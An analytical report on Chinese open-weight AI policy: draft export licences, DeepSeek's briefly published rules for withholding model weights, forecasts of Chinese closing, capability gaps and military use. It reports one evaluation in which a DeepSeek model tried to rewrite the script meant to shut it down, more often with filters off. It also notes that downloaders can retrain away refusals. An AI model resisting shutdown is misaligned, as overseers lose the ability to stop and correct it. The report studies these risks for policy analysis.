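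The less comforting reading is that a developer would now need state approval for each large new model, whereas until October it could publish unless somebody stopped it. AsiaOne described the draft as a way for companies to keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained "greater oversight" of sensitive transfers. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the aim was to better regulate access to Chinese technologies. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, published in the summer, before there was a draft, advised businesses not to assume that every future Chinese release would come with weights, and to keep a backup supplier. That advice is still sound for anyone who depends on the next model.

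Beijing already had a veto over releases, which is one objection to the veto reading. It can pressure any Chinese company informally, as Webster pointed out, and it did not need a catalogue to hold up a release. But a licence requirement would make blocking a release more routine. Officials would learn of each release in advance, one ministry would be responsible for the answer, and a refusal would need no special intervention by senior leaders. Officials could also hold up a release by leaving the application unanswered, which is easier than summoning the founder of a famous company.

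The effect on open releases therefore depends largely on what "automatic" means. China has long used automatic licences for some freely traded goods whose volumes it wants to monitor, and officials have to grant one to anybody who applies correctly. If the same rule applied to open models, the licence would be little more than a notification. But the ministries would be applying it to restricted technology, for which they can normally refuse a licence. The spokesperson said companies could "basically" export once they had filed a report, but did not explain when they could not.

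The final rules could settle how the controls affect open releases better than further statements about openness would. They could set a deadline after which a licence counts as granted, list the grounds for refusal, and say whether a developer needs a new licence for each model update. Without such rules, officials could delay a release without refusing it. A company that releases a corrected version every few weeks could manage with a licensing procedure that takes a day, but not with one that takes a month.

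Events in October and November 2026 favour the milder reading so far. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the announcement and published the weights 12 or 13 days later, compared with 11 days for Kimi K3 in July, so the new duty caused no visible delay. Moonshot was not one of the two companies named as registered in October, but its model was well above 2 trillion weights.

On 21 November the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, celebrated the release. Its article *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026) described K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world and reported that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads. Officials who disliked the release would hardly have wanted such an article. But K3.1 Pro was released under the registration duty, and nobody has yet had to obtain an automatic licence for an open model. The government may also feel differently about a future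 model that can do what Mythos does.

### When the list may become final

The ministries had published neither a final nor an amended list by 28 October, when Token Runner checked their pages, and Announcement No. 48 gives no date for one. Recent revisions took much longer than the month allowed for comments. The ministries published a draft on 30 December 2022 and the final catalogue, which banned exports of technology for making some rare-earth magnets, almost a year later. They proposed controls on methods of making battery materials on 2 January 2025 and adopted them six and a half months later, in July.

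At that pace, the AI list would become final between May and October 2027. The ministries could move faster if they were worried about a particular model, as they may have been about TikTok's algorithm in 2020. They could also change the thresholds. By mid-2027, a model with 2 trillion weights may no longer be unusual, and the spokesperson said the ministries would remove technology from the catalogue once it became outdated. Until the ministries adopt a final list, developers have to register the exports the draft covers.

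## DeepSeek's December 2026 rules for withholding model weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on its models' most serious risks. The company promised to keep releasing weights but described for the first time when it would withhold them. If a model matches the leading closed systems in a dangerous skill, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless its own analysis finds a margin of safety.

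The document was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported the removal and described the policy from copies that users had saved. DeepSeek is not known to have given a reason. It may have wanted to correct the text or calm developers who feared it was giving up open source, or officials may have objected. Staff can still follow the policy internally, but outsiders no longer have an official text to hold the company to.

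DeepSeek had already evaluated such risks internally and kept the results private, according to unnamed sources in a South China Morning Post story that Chang and Hsiao relayed in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had also made voluntary safety pledges, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed alongside the Seoul Commitments of May 2024. Those commitments encouraged developers to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what to do if a model had them. The December policy is much more specific about what DeepSeek must do before it publishes a model.

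### Separate approvals for hosting and for weights

DeepSeek now decides separately whether to host a model and whether to release its weights, and it keeps control only over the hosted version. A model approved for its website, app and API does not automatically qualify for download, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.

The policy covers what DeepSeek calls systemic risks, which come from powerful capabilities with both good and harmful uses, as IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) explained. DeepSeek tests for four of them:

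- **Cyberattack:** the model could help someone carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological harm:** it could make such weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread.
- **Manipulation:** it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions.
- **Loss of human control:** people could no longer reliably steer the model, change it or shut it down, for example because it copies or improves itself.

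In each area, evaluators first test what the model can do. They then test whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards on the website or in the downloaded version reduce the risk enough. To illustrate the difference between ability and tendency, 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, distinguished a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to from one that does deceive them.

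That difference matters less once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can train the model to deceive. For an open release, DeepSeek should therefore judge the model more by what it can do than by how well it behaves.

### How DeepSeek sets the level

DeepSeek assigns each new model one of three levels in each risk area. It does this by comparing the model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API.

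| Level | Ability in the risk area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, risk-reduction measures and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis with a recorded safety margin, and committee approval |

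A red line is a level of danger that a model must not reach. DeepSeek draws on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 reported that DeepSeek uses five red lines across the four risk areas. The red lines take into account where the model runs, where the threat comes from and what the model enables. For instance, a model that can break into a poorly defended network is more worrying if a criminal can run it privately than if it runs only inside a security company's test system.

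For L2, DeepSeek must prefer safeguards that keep working after release. It must also test the model without online filters and consider releasing it in stages, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). When estimating risk, staff must record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain they are and why. They must also record how much danger the release adds, both by itself and together with other releases.

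DeepSeek's rules would have put Kimi K3 at L2 for cyberattacks, because in the British and American government tests of July 2026 it was better at them than the strongest open model of the previous month but clearly worse than the best American models. Any company that publishes the most capable open model yet is likely to reach L2 in at least one area. For a leading developer such as DeepSeek, committee approval should therefore become a normal part of releasing a flagship model.

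### A model with one dangerous skill

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is unremarkable overall but excellent at hacking. The scores in this table are invented, and higher scores mean a greater ability to cause harm.

| Risk area | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 70 | 50 | 70 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 40 | 55 | 75 | L1 |
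| Manipulation | 45 | 55 | 65 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Average | 50 | 52.5 | 70 | Not used |

The model equals the best closed system in cyberattack, so it is rated L3 in that area, and a single L3 rating triggers the strictest conditions. If DeepSeek went by the model's average performance, which is slightly below that of the best open model, it would assign L1 and publish the weights after an ordinary assessment.

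DeepSeek would then test the model without filters and compare its hacking ability with the red line for cyberattacks. If evaluators found and recorded a sufficient margin below that line, the ethics committee could still approve the release. L3 is therefore not a ban, because even the best closed models may be well short of the line.

If the margin was too small, DeepSeek could pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Retraining might lower the cyber score to 48, below the best open model's, which would make the new version L1 in every area. DeepSeek could then publish that version and, if the original passed the separate approval for hosted access, sell access to the original through its API.

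DeepSeek's procedure could now lead it to release a weaker version of a model while keeping a stronger one in-house, which would be a change of practice. According to one account of Liang's leaked talk to investors in May, he said the company would not do this.

### Testing the model that people will download

Safety tests of R1 showed that DeepSeek's online filter makes a large difference, but people who download the model do not get the filter. Tests with the filter on would therefore measure a different product from the one DeepSeek publishes.

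The same problem came up in an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, published on 25 November. A DeepSeek model sometimes tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down, and did so more often without the filters. DeepSeek deserves some credit for paying outsiders to look for such behaviour. But Concordia AI also helped write DeepSeek's red lines, so a tester that had no part in writing them would provide a better check.

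With its filters off, the model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download the weights can undo much of that with further training. Neither 程 nor 刘 mentions a test in which evaluators retrain the model to stop refusing and then measure what it can do. Without such a test, DeepSeek could still underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

### Who decides, and what the public will learn

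At L2 and above, DeepSeek can release weights only if its AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee approves. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of the people who manage its release.

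The independence rule is useful because a team with a launch date has a reason to want good test results. It does less to make the committee impartial, because the managers, product staff and safety team who sit on it all work for a company that gains or loses by the decision. An outside expert who attends only by invitation can do little to change that.

DeepSeek promised a model card, a short factual description, with every general-purpose model it releases, and a technical report "where appropriate". Together, these documents are to cover the model's design and size, its training data in general terms, its licence and its known limitations. They must also confirm that DeepSeek carried out the risk evaluation, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including any from outside testers) and give reasons for the release. This would fill the worst gap in the V4 report, which has no section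 on safety.

The promise is weaker when DeepSeek decides not to publish weights. A model available only through the API would still get a card listing its distribution channels. But DeepSeek has promised only to give its reasons for releasing a model, so it could explain why hosted access is safe without saying why it withheld the weights. A model it never released at all would get no card.

### The case for openness

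In 程's account of the policy, DeepSeek argued that open weights speed up research, encourage economic innovation and let outsiders check how a model behaves. Users can also keep their data on their own machines and build defences suited to their needs, so that they depend less on a single supplier. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* added that security staff can run a model locally to protect their systems, and that other developers can use it to build safety tools.

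The events of 2026 support at least two of these arguments. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its customers had no copy they could run themselves, whereas a company running R1 on its own servers could have kept using it. In July, the British and American testers could run only part of their usual programme on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. With the weights, they could have set up the model as they liked.

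The defensive argument is harder to judge. A hospital can use an open model to find flaws in its software, but so can a criminal planning to attack it. The criminal needs only one flaw that works, while the hospital has to find and repair many, often without disrupting patient care. Defenders still benefit if they have people able to use the model and get it early, which a staged release could help with. DeepSeek would have to estimate the defensive benefit and the misuse for each model and could easily get the balance wrong, but counting only the misuse would also be a mistake.

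### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have done

Other Chinese developers have mostly tried to make the models themselves less dangerous. 观察者网 reported that Alibaba and Tencent had announced steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with the risks of open weights in mind. Moonshot had already cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

If a developer succeeds in removing a model's ability to help attackers, every copy of the weights keeps that protection. But defenders lose some of the same skills. Alibaba tried to avoid this loss in Qwen4-Max by keeping data on finding and repairing flaws, though a model that finds flaws well also helps attackers. Outsiders cannot tell how much ability a developer has removed without test results from before and after the change.

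DeepSeek listed removing dangerous capabilities as one of several options, so its approach is compatible with those of its competitors, but it added a rule about when to withhold the weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* called this China's first policy on frontier risks written specifically for open-weight distribution, and neither Alibaba, Tencent nor Moonshot is known to have published an equivalent. Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot, which released K3.1 Pro's weights, and Alibaba, which kept Qwen4-Max's private, rated the danger differently or had different business plans.

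If several developers measured their models against the red lines in the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and published the results, a customer or regulator could see which company had accepted more risk. DeepSeek has committed to the red lines, but not to publishing how each model measures against them.

### Levels that move with competitors

The levels are relative, so a model's rating can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the leading closed developers reach a cyber score of 90 and a competitor then publishes an open model that scores 75. The hypothetical DeepSeek model, which scores 70, is now weaker than the best open model and falls from L3 to L1, where it needs neither a red-line analysis nor committee approval.

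This makes sense if attackers can already download a better model that is just as easy to use, since publishing a weaker one then gives them little. But Kimi K3.1 Pro needs expensive servers. A DeepSeek model that was slightly worse at hacking but ran on one graphics card would be available to many more criminals, and DeepSeek's rules could still put it at L1.

The rules also make DeepSeek depend on its competitors' caution. If Moonshot or Z.ai published a model it should have withheld, the best open score would rise and DeepSeek could publish anything slightly weaker under its ordinary procedure. A competitor with similar rules could then do the same. DeepSeek's staff are supposed to record how much a release adds to the total danger, which might stop this, but the L1 procedure does not require them to compare that total with a red line.

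If DeepSeek's models always trailed those of closed developers by a few months in every risk area, they would never reach L3, however dangerous they became in absolute terms. They would reach L2 whenever they beat the best open model, and the red-line analysis would then be the main protection. The relative levels in effect determine when DeepSeek has to do that analysis, and the policy would be safer if every flagship model had to undergo it.

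DeepSeek may also struggle to measure the leading closed models. Anthropic does not sell to China and has given the least restricted versions of its Mythos models only to selected organisations. Because DeepSeek compares its models with those available through an API, it may leave out the strongest restricted systems. This would make the policy stricter, since a model reaches L3 sooner if it has to match a weaker one.

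### Judgement and unpublished margins

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so it has to decide what counts as matching a competitor. Even a test with clear results may not settle that. Suppose a DeepSeek model completes a simulated attack in 5 of 10 attempts and the best closed model does so in 6. The difference could easily be due to chance, so a cautious evaluator would call the two equal and assign L3. An evaluator under pressure to launch could call the DeepSeek model weaker and assign L2.

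A fixed limit on hacking test scores would measure danger better than MOFCOM's thresholds for size and computation, but a developer could train its model to score just below the limit, and the test would soon be out of date. DeepSeek could keep relying on its experts but give them less discretion by announcing the tests, the number of attempts and what it counts as a tie before it sees the results.

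At L3 the decision depends heavily on the safety margin, which DeepSeek must record but has not committed to publishing in full. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how close a model came to helping someone build a weapon might itself help that person. But DeepSeek could record a very thin margin, and readers of the model card would see only a summary. An independent evaluator could inspect the full analysis in confidence and report whether it supports the decision. Otherwise, foreign companies that use the weights for sensitive work may have to repeat the safety tests themselves.

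Liu doubted that companies would follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests, and mentioned that OpenAI had paused training of some models and Anthropic had postponed its next large training run. Both companies lost time to competitors. DeepSeek has not yet had to make a comparable sacrifice under its new policy. The first real test will come when DeepSeek wants to publish a model and its evaluators object.

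### How to tell safety from revenue or a state order

If DeepSeek does withhold a model's weights, it will probably cite safety, whatever the actual reason. Outsiders can compare that explanation with the policy. A genuine safety decision should name the risk area, the level and the test results that caused concern. It would be more convincing if outside evaluators who had tried the model without filters agreed. It would also help if DeepSeek tightened its hosted service in the same area, since a company worried about a model's hacking skill would be unlikely to sell it through an API with weak cyber safeguards.

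The relative levels also help show whether DeepSeek is withholding weights for safety or revenue. Once a competitor has published a more dangerous model, the official reason for withholding DeepSeek's mostly disappears. If DeepSeek still withheld the weights without identifying a remaining danger, revenue would be the more likely explanation. Revenue would also be more likely if DeepSeek withheld a model rated L1 in all four areas, or published no rating while raising its API price. A stricter licence would suggest concern about competing hosts, since criminals ignore licence terms.

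Withholding a model's weights can serve both safety and revenue. Outsiders would therefore learn less about DeepSeek's motives from any statement of principle than from evidence that safety concerns had also led it to hold back a small model with little commercial value or delay a profitable hosted launch.

State involvement would be the hardest to detect. A model that DeepSeek's committee had approved might still need an automatic licence under the draft export controls, and a delay could begin at either stage. If several companies with models of different size and capability halted releases in the same week, that would suggest state involvement more than separate safety reviews. It would also suggest state involvement if DeepSeek announced a release with its risk results, then cancelled it without new test findings.

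Officials might also prefer that DeepSeek not publish its risk results. Chang and Hsiao described Beijing's caution as one reason Chinese companies do not publish such information. An analysis of how a model could attack Chinese power stations would be sensitive even if nobody had ordered the company to withhold the weights. DeepSeek could then be telling the truth about safety but unable to prove it. It could help its case by letting a trusted outside tester confirm the risk level without publishing the details.

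## Forecasts that Chinese developers would stop publishing, compared with the record

Observers had been predicting an end to China's open releases for more than a year before DeepSeek set out the conditions under which it would withhold weights. Some expected the state to take over AI research. Others thought companies would stop giving models away once they caught up with American developers or ran short of money. A few expected openness to last because it served Chinese business and diplomacy too well to give up.

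### A state takeover that has not happened

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, their best guess at how AI would develop over the next few years. In their scenario, China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but in mid-2026 he decides that China can't ignore the AI race. He begins to nationalise AI research, and companies immediately have to share information. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by "DeepCent", a fictional company representing China's leading developer. The state builds them a data centre and secure housing at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

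This part of the scenario is about control of the research rather than publication. But a state collective working at a closed site would be very unlikely to release its weights where Americans could download them, so this part amounts to a forecast of state-directed concealment.

| Prediction for mid-2026 | Events to early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind in October | Right |
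| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | The United States has about nine times as much as China | Nearly right |
| China's leader begins to nationalise AI research | The state invested in DeepSeek, but Liang kept control | Mostly wrong |
| Companies have to share their research with each other | No report of this | Wrong so far |
| Almost half of China's AI computing power serves one collective | No report of this | Wrong so far |
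| The best researchers merge under one company within a year | The companies still compete | Not yet due |

The computing estimate comes from Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, China has a tenth of the two countries' total and rather less than a tenth of the world's. In late October 2026, Parrack still discussed pooling Chinese computing power as a hypothetical.

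The state has put money into DeepSeek. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarised a Chinese report that Liang had led a 50-billion-yuan funding round (roughly $7 billion), in which institutional investors, including the Chinese government, supplied 30 billion yuan and Liang kept full voting control. Owning shares without votes falls well short of running the company. Officials have also restricted travel and required export registration, but they have left the developers as separate businesses.

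The scenario's dates may be too early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario placed these events in mid-2026, about 15 months after its publication. At 65% of the pace, they would come after 15 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 23 months, in about March 2027. Slower progress only partly explains the missed forecast, because the 65% figure measures technology, not politics, and Chinese models were already as close to the American ones as the scenario required.

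The forecasts may also have been wrong about what Chinese leaders want. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government, and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most mental work. Competing suppliers of cheap models suit widespread use better than one secret laboratory does.

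FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's timelines, noticed the difference early. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written that same month, a forecaster found many of the American events uncomfortably close to the scenario but China "noticeably absent", and took this absence as evidence against China having a major role. Kimi K3 appeared three months later, so that conclusion was premature, but the observation that the merger had not happened still holds.

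### Predictions about money

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that Chinese developers could no longer afford to give away their best work. Alibaba had just launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni as hosted products, and Z.ai was doing the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk did not expect the Chinese state to make up the difference. It thought developers would keep releasing smaller or weaker models, which attract foreign users and are useful in robots.

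DeepSeek released V4's weights that same month. Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot with Kimi K3 in July, so ChinaTalk was wrong about three of the most important startups, at least up to December. It was closer to right about Alibaba, which now sells Qwen4-Max and gives away a small Qwen4 model.

ChinaTalk's reasoning was sound, but the startups found more money than it expected. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI (2026), although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reported that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from about $200 million in April to about $300 million in June. Investors were evidently willing to pay for companies that publish their flagship models. If share prices fall, ChinaTalk's prediction could still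 come true.

### Predictions of lasting openness, and of a mixture

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that open source brings the Communist Party too many political advantages for it to give up, as reported in The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* in late July 2026. Ngor Luong gave an industrial reason in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026): open models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics and robots, where it also produces information from real operations. Sheehan's forecast has held up. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max doesn't refute it, because he was writing about the Party's policy, not every company's.

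The Strategist expected "a bit of both" open and closed models. Technicians at Moonshot had told its contributor in May that the research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed model. Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7 closed, but two days after Xi's speech of 17 July it promised to open Qwen3.8. The Strategist thought the speech was probably the reason. But a statement from the same Shanghai conference called for governments to respect companies' "independent choices", which left Alibaba free to keep its next flagship closed.

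This forecast matches events best, but it was also the least likely to be wrong. Its riskier claim, that China may withhold a model of "unprecedented power", is untested because no Chinese developer is known to have such a model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had described a similar division of labour in People's Daily in May 2025, calling open and closed source the industry's "two legs", which together serve the ecosystem and protect national security. Z.ai has kept releasing its flagship models.

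Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted* (2026) also forecast that China and the United States would keep separate national security programmes while treating civilian AI as a public good. If that happens, outsiders will learn very little about the secret programmes from open releases, even as the number of releases grows.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Other observers think companies choose openness when they are behind. Techstrong TV's *When the Have-Nots Become the Haves* presented it as an old way to catch up, in which a company without customers gives its product away and becomes protective once it has something to lose. This argument depends on how close the Chinese models are to the leading ones.

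The most useful estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones are in months. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scores 162 on the ECI. As a reader pointed out in reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that score on 23 April, so the gap was six months.

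A six-month lag is fairly ordinary. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In May 2026, CAISI used its own tests to estimate that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. Moonshot does better on other measures, and its K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index.

Percentages make the gap look smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Kimi K3's ECI score of 158 was also 3% below Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 163. But a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero, and a few points at the top can take months to gain.

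The gap hasn't closed steadily either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, uses Epoch's chart to estimate the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The low point was due to R1, so DeepSeek gave away its model when a Chinese company had come closest to the frontier, the opposite of what the catch-up argument would predict.

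The gap may now grow. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

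### What changes for a company that catches up

A developer decides separately whether to publish each model's weights, so the argument is easier to examine by listing what the developer gains and loses by doing so.

| Effect of publishing | Developer well behind | Developer level with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Valuable, because few people would notice the model otherwise | Less valuable, because a leading model attracts attention anyway |
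| Sales lost to other hosts | Small, because customers who want the best buy American | Large, because the developer could charge those customers itself |
| Methods revealed to competitors | They mostly know them | They may learn something new |
| Help to attackers | Better closed models already exist | The model may offer abilities nobody else sells |
| Use in Chinese industry and abroad | Valuable | Still valuable |

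The lost sales could be very large. An investor told Axios, in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. If 95 routine queries cost $1 each and 5 difficult ones cost $50 each, the difficult ones bring in $250 of the $345 total, or 72%. If the difficult queries cost only $10 each, their share falls to 34%. A company has much more to lose by publishing its weights if its model can answer the difficult queries.

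Foreign demand gives Chinese developers reasons both to keep publishing weights and to stop. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that text models earn little in China and that foreign customers had become the main source of growth. Many of those customers want weights they can run themselves, but developers earn more if the customers pay for hosted access.

Kimi K3 was a good test of these forecasts. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one public comparison of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model had reset the race overnight. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, people in Washington who had thought China was months or more than a year away from a model like Mythos now thought one might be close. Moonshot still published the weights on the day it had promised.

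Competition inside China helps explain this. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* noted that Chinese models are much closer to each other than to American ones. If Moonshot closed its next model, customers who want weights could go to Z.ai or DeepSeek. A company therefore has to be close to the Americans and well ahead of its Chinese competitors before it benefits from closing its models. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max even though the model trailed Kimi K3.1 on one of Alibaba's own published benchmarks, but Alibaba can sell the model through its cloud business. So far, a company's business model has been a better predictor of closing than its distance from the frontier.

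The argument also assumes that the last few months of the gap are as easy to close as the earlier ones. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divided Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation from American models and other means. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of at least 44.8 million improper exchanges with Claude, allegations that SCSP repeated as unverified. A company that learns by copying the leader's answers can follow closely but will struggle to get ahead. If distillation matters as much as tilmanr and Schaeffer suspect, Chinese developers may never reach the point where the argument says they should stop publishing.

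Unlike the other drawbacks of publishing, the risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, not on how it ranks against other models. If American developers advance fast enough, a Chinese model could remain six months behind and still become dangerous to publish. Publishing it might then do great harm even if the developer lost few exclusive sales, so either the developer or the state could have reason to withhold the weights.

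### Military and police use

China's military began using DeepSeek's models soon after R1's release. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) summarised a March 2025 South China Morning Post report that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was also looking into combat uses. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified procurement documents showing that the PLA was adopting DeepSeek, and experts who wanted to connect it to command, communications and surveillance. Powerful institutions in the PLA supported using DeepSeek, but others doubted that it was much use to them.

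About a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations mentioned DeepSeek in 2025, Taiwan News reported. A Reuters investigation, which The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025, covered a wider set of patents, tenders and papers. The projects they described included packs of robot dogs and drone swarms that track targets on their own. Reuters could not establish that all the products existed. How the weapons work and how many the army has deployed are state secrets.

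SCSP found documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites research papers on models that developers distilled from other models for surveillance, policing and cyber operations. Some of the material used for distillation came from American companies. SiliconANGLE (2026), relaying Reuters, described a PLA cyber unit that used answers from OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 to build a small model for handling sensitive source code on military networks.

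Military use doesn't require a secret version of R1 or V4, because an army unit can download the public weights and train them further on classified documents without telling DeepSeek. The new model may well be a state secret, even though DeepSeek has withheld nothing. Military use therefore gives officials a reason to want strong open models as well as a reason to restrict them.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also advertises much of what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analyses thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests are good evidence of the PLA's ambitions, but they presumably leave out its most sensitive projects.

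### Unreleased models and missing facts

Every developer sometimes has an internal model better than its public one, if only between the end of training and the launch. Reuters' sources said MOFCOM's talks in the summer of 2026 covered unreleased models, and MiniMax registered some models before release. Neither shows that a company has finished a model and hidden it. The best-documented case of a developer withholding its strongest model is American. FutureSearch noted that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 40 organisations.

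A developer may miss a planned release because the model isn't finished. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources blamed part of the delay on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip restrictions could push the launch into 2027. An outsider who knew the plan might have suspected the new export controls instead, since the model is above the size threshold. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model of 750 billion weights.

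DeepSeek's silence about chips is more suggestive. Its V3 paper named the chips used in training, but the V4 report doesn't, as CFR pointed out. American officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If so, DeepSeek would have legal and commercial reasons to say nothing, and Chinese officials would also have a reason to keep the chips secret, since naming them could help Washington cut off the supply. CFR added that V4 runs best on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. If that is right, the state influenced the model's design and still let DeepSeek publish the weights.

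### Signs of each kind of withholding

In this table, "no" means that there is no public report.

| Kind of withholding | What would point to it | Seen by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial closing | A company sells its best model and gives away a smaller one | Yes, Alibaba with Qwen4 |
| Commercial closing | A licence makes large hosting companies ask permission | Yes, Alibaba and Moonshot |
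| Commercial closing | The hosted version has features missing from the download | Yes, Alibaba and MiniMax |
| Safety withholding | A developer sets rules for withholding weights | Yes, DeepSeek, though it took them down the next day |
| Safety withholding | It withholds a particular model and publishes the worrying test results | No |
| Safety withholding | It holds back a model with little commercial value | No |
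| State-directed concealment | An official or leaked order to withhold a model | No |
| State-directed concealment | Several developers cancel releases at once without new test results | No |
| State-directed concealment | The army or police have a stronger version than the public | No |
| State-directed concealment | A developer stops disclosing facts useful to foreign governments | Yes, DeepSeek on V4's chips, but it had its own reasons too |

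Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights four days after UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. This timing suggests that the company was not withholding the weights for safety reasons.

The evidence for commercial closing is much stronger than for the other two, but it is also much easier to find, because a company that wants customers has to announce a price and a licence. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observed that neither governments nor companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, so outsiders seldom see the true state of the competition until something like R1 reveals it.

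How much the silence is worth depends on how well a programme could hide. Let p be the probability that it exists before one considers the silence, and q the chance that an existing programme would produce no reports. If there would certainly be no reports without a programme, the probability after hearing nothing is:

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and a small team inside one company has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the silence lowers the probability only slightly, to 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8%. A merger of China's best researchers and half its AI computing power at a nuclear plant would be far harder to hide. If its chance of going unnoticed were 10%, the probability would fall from 10% to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1%.

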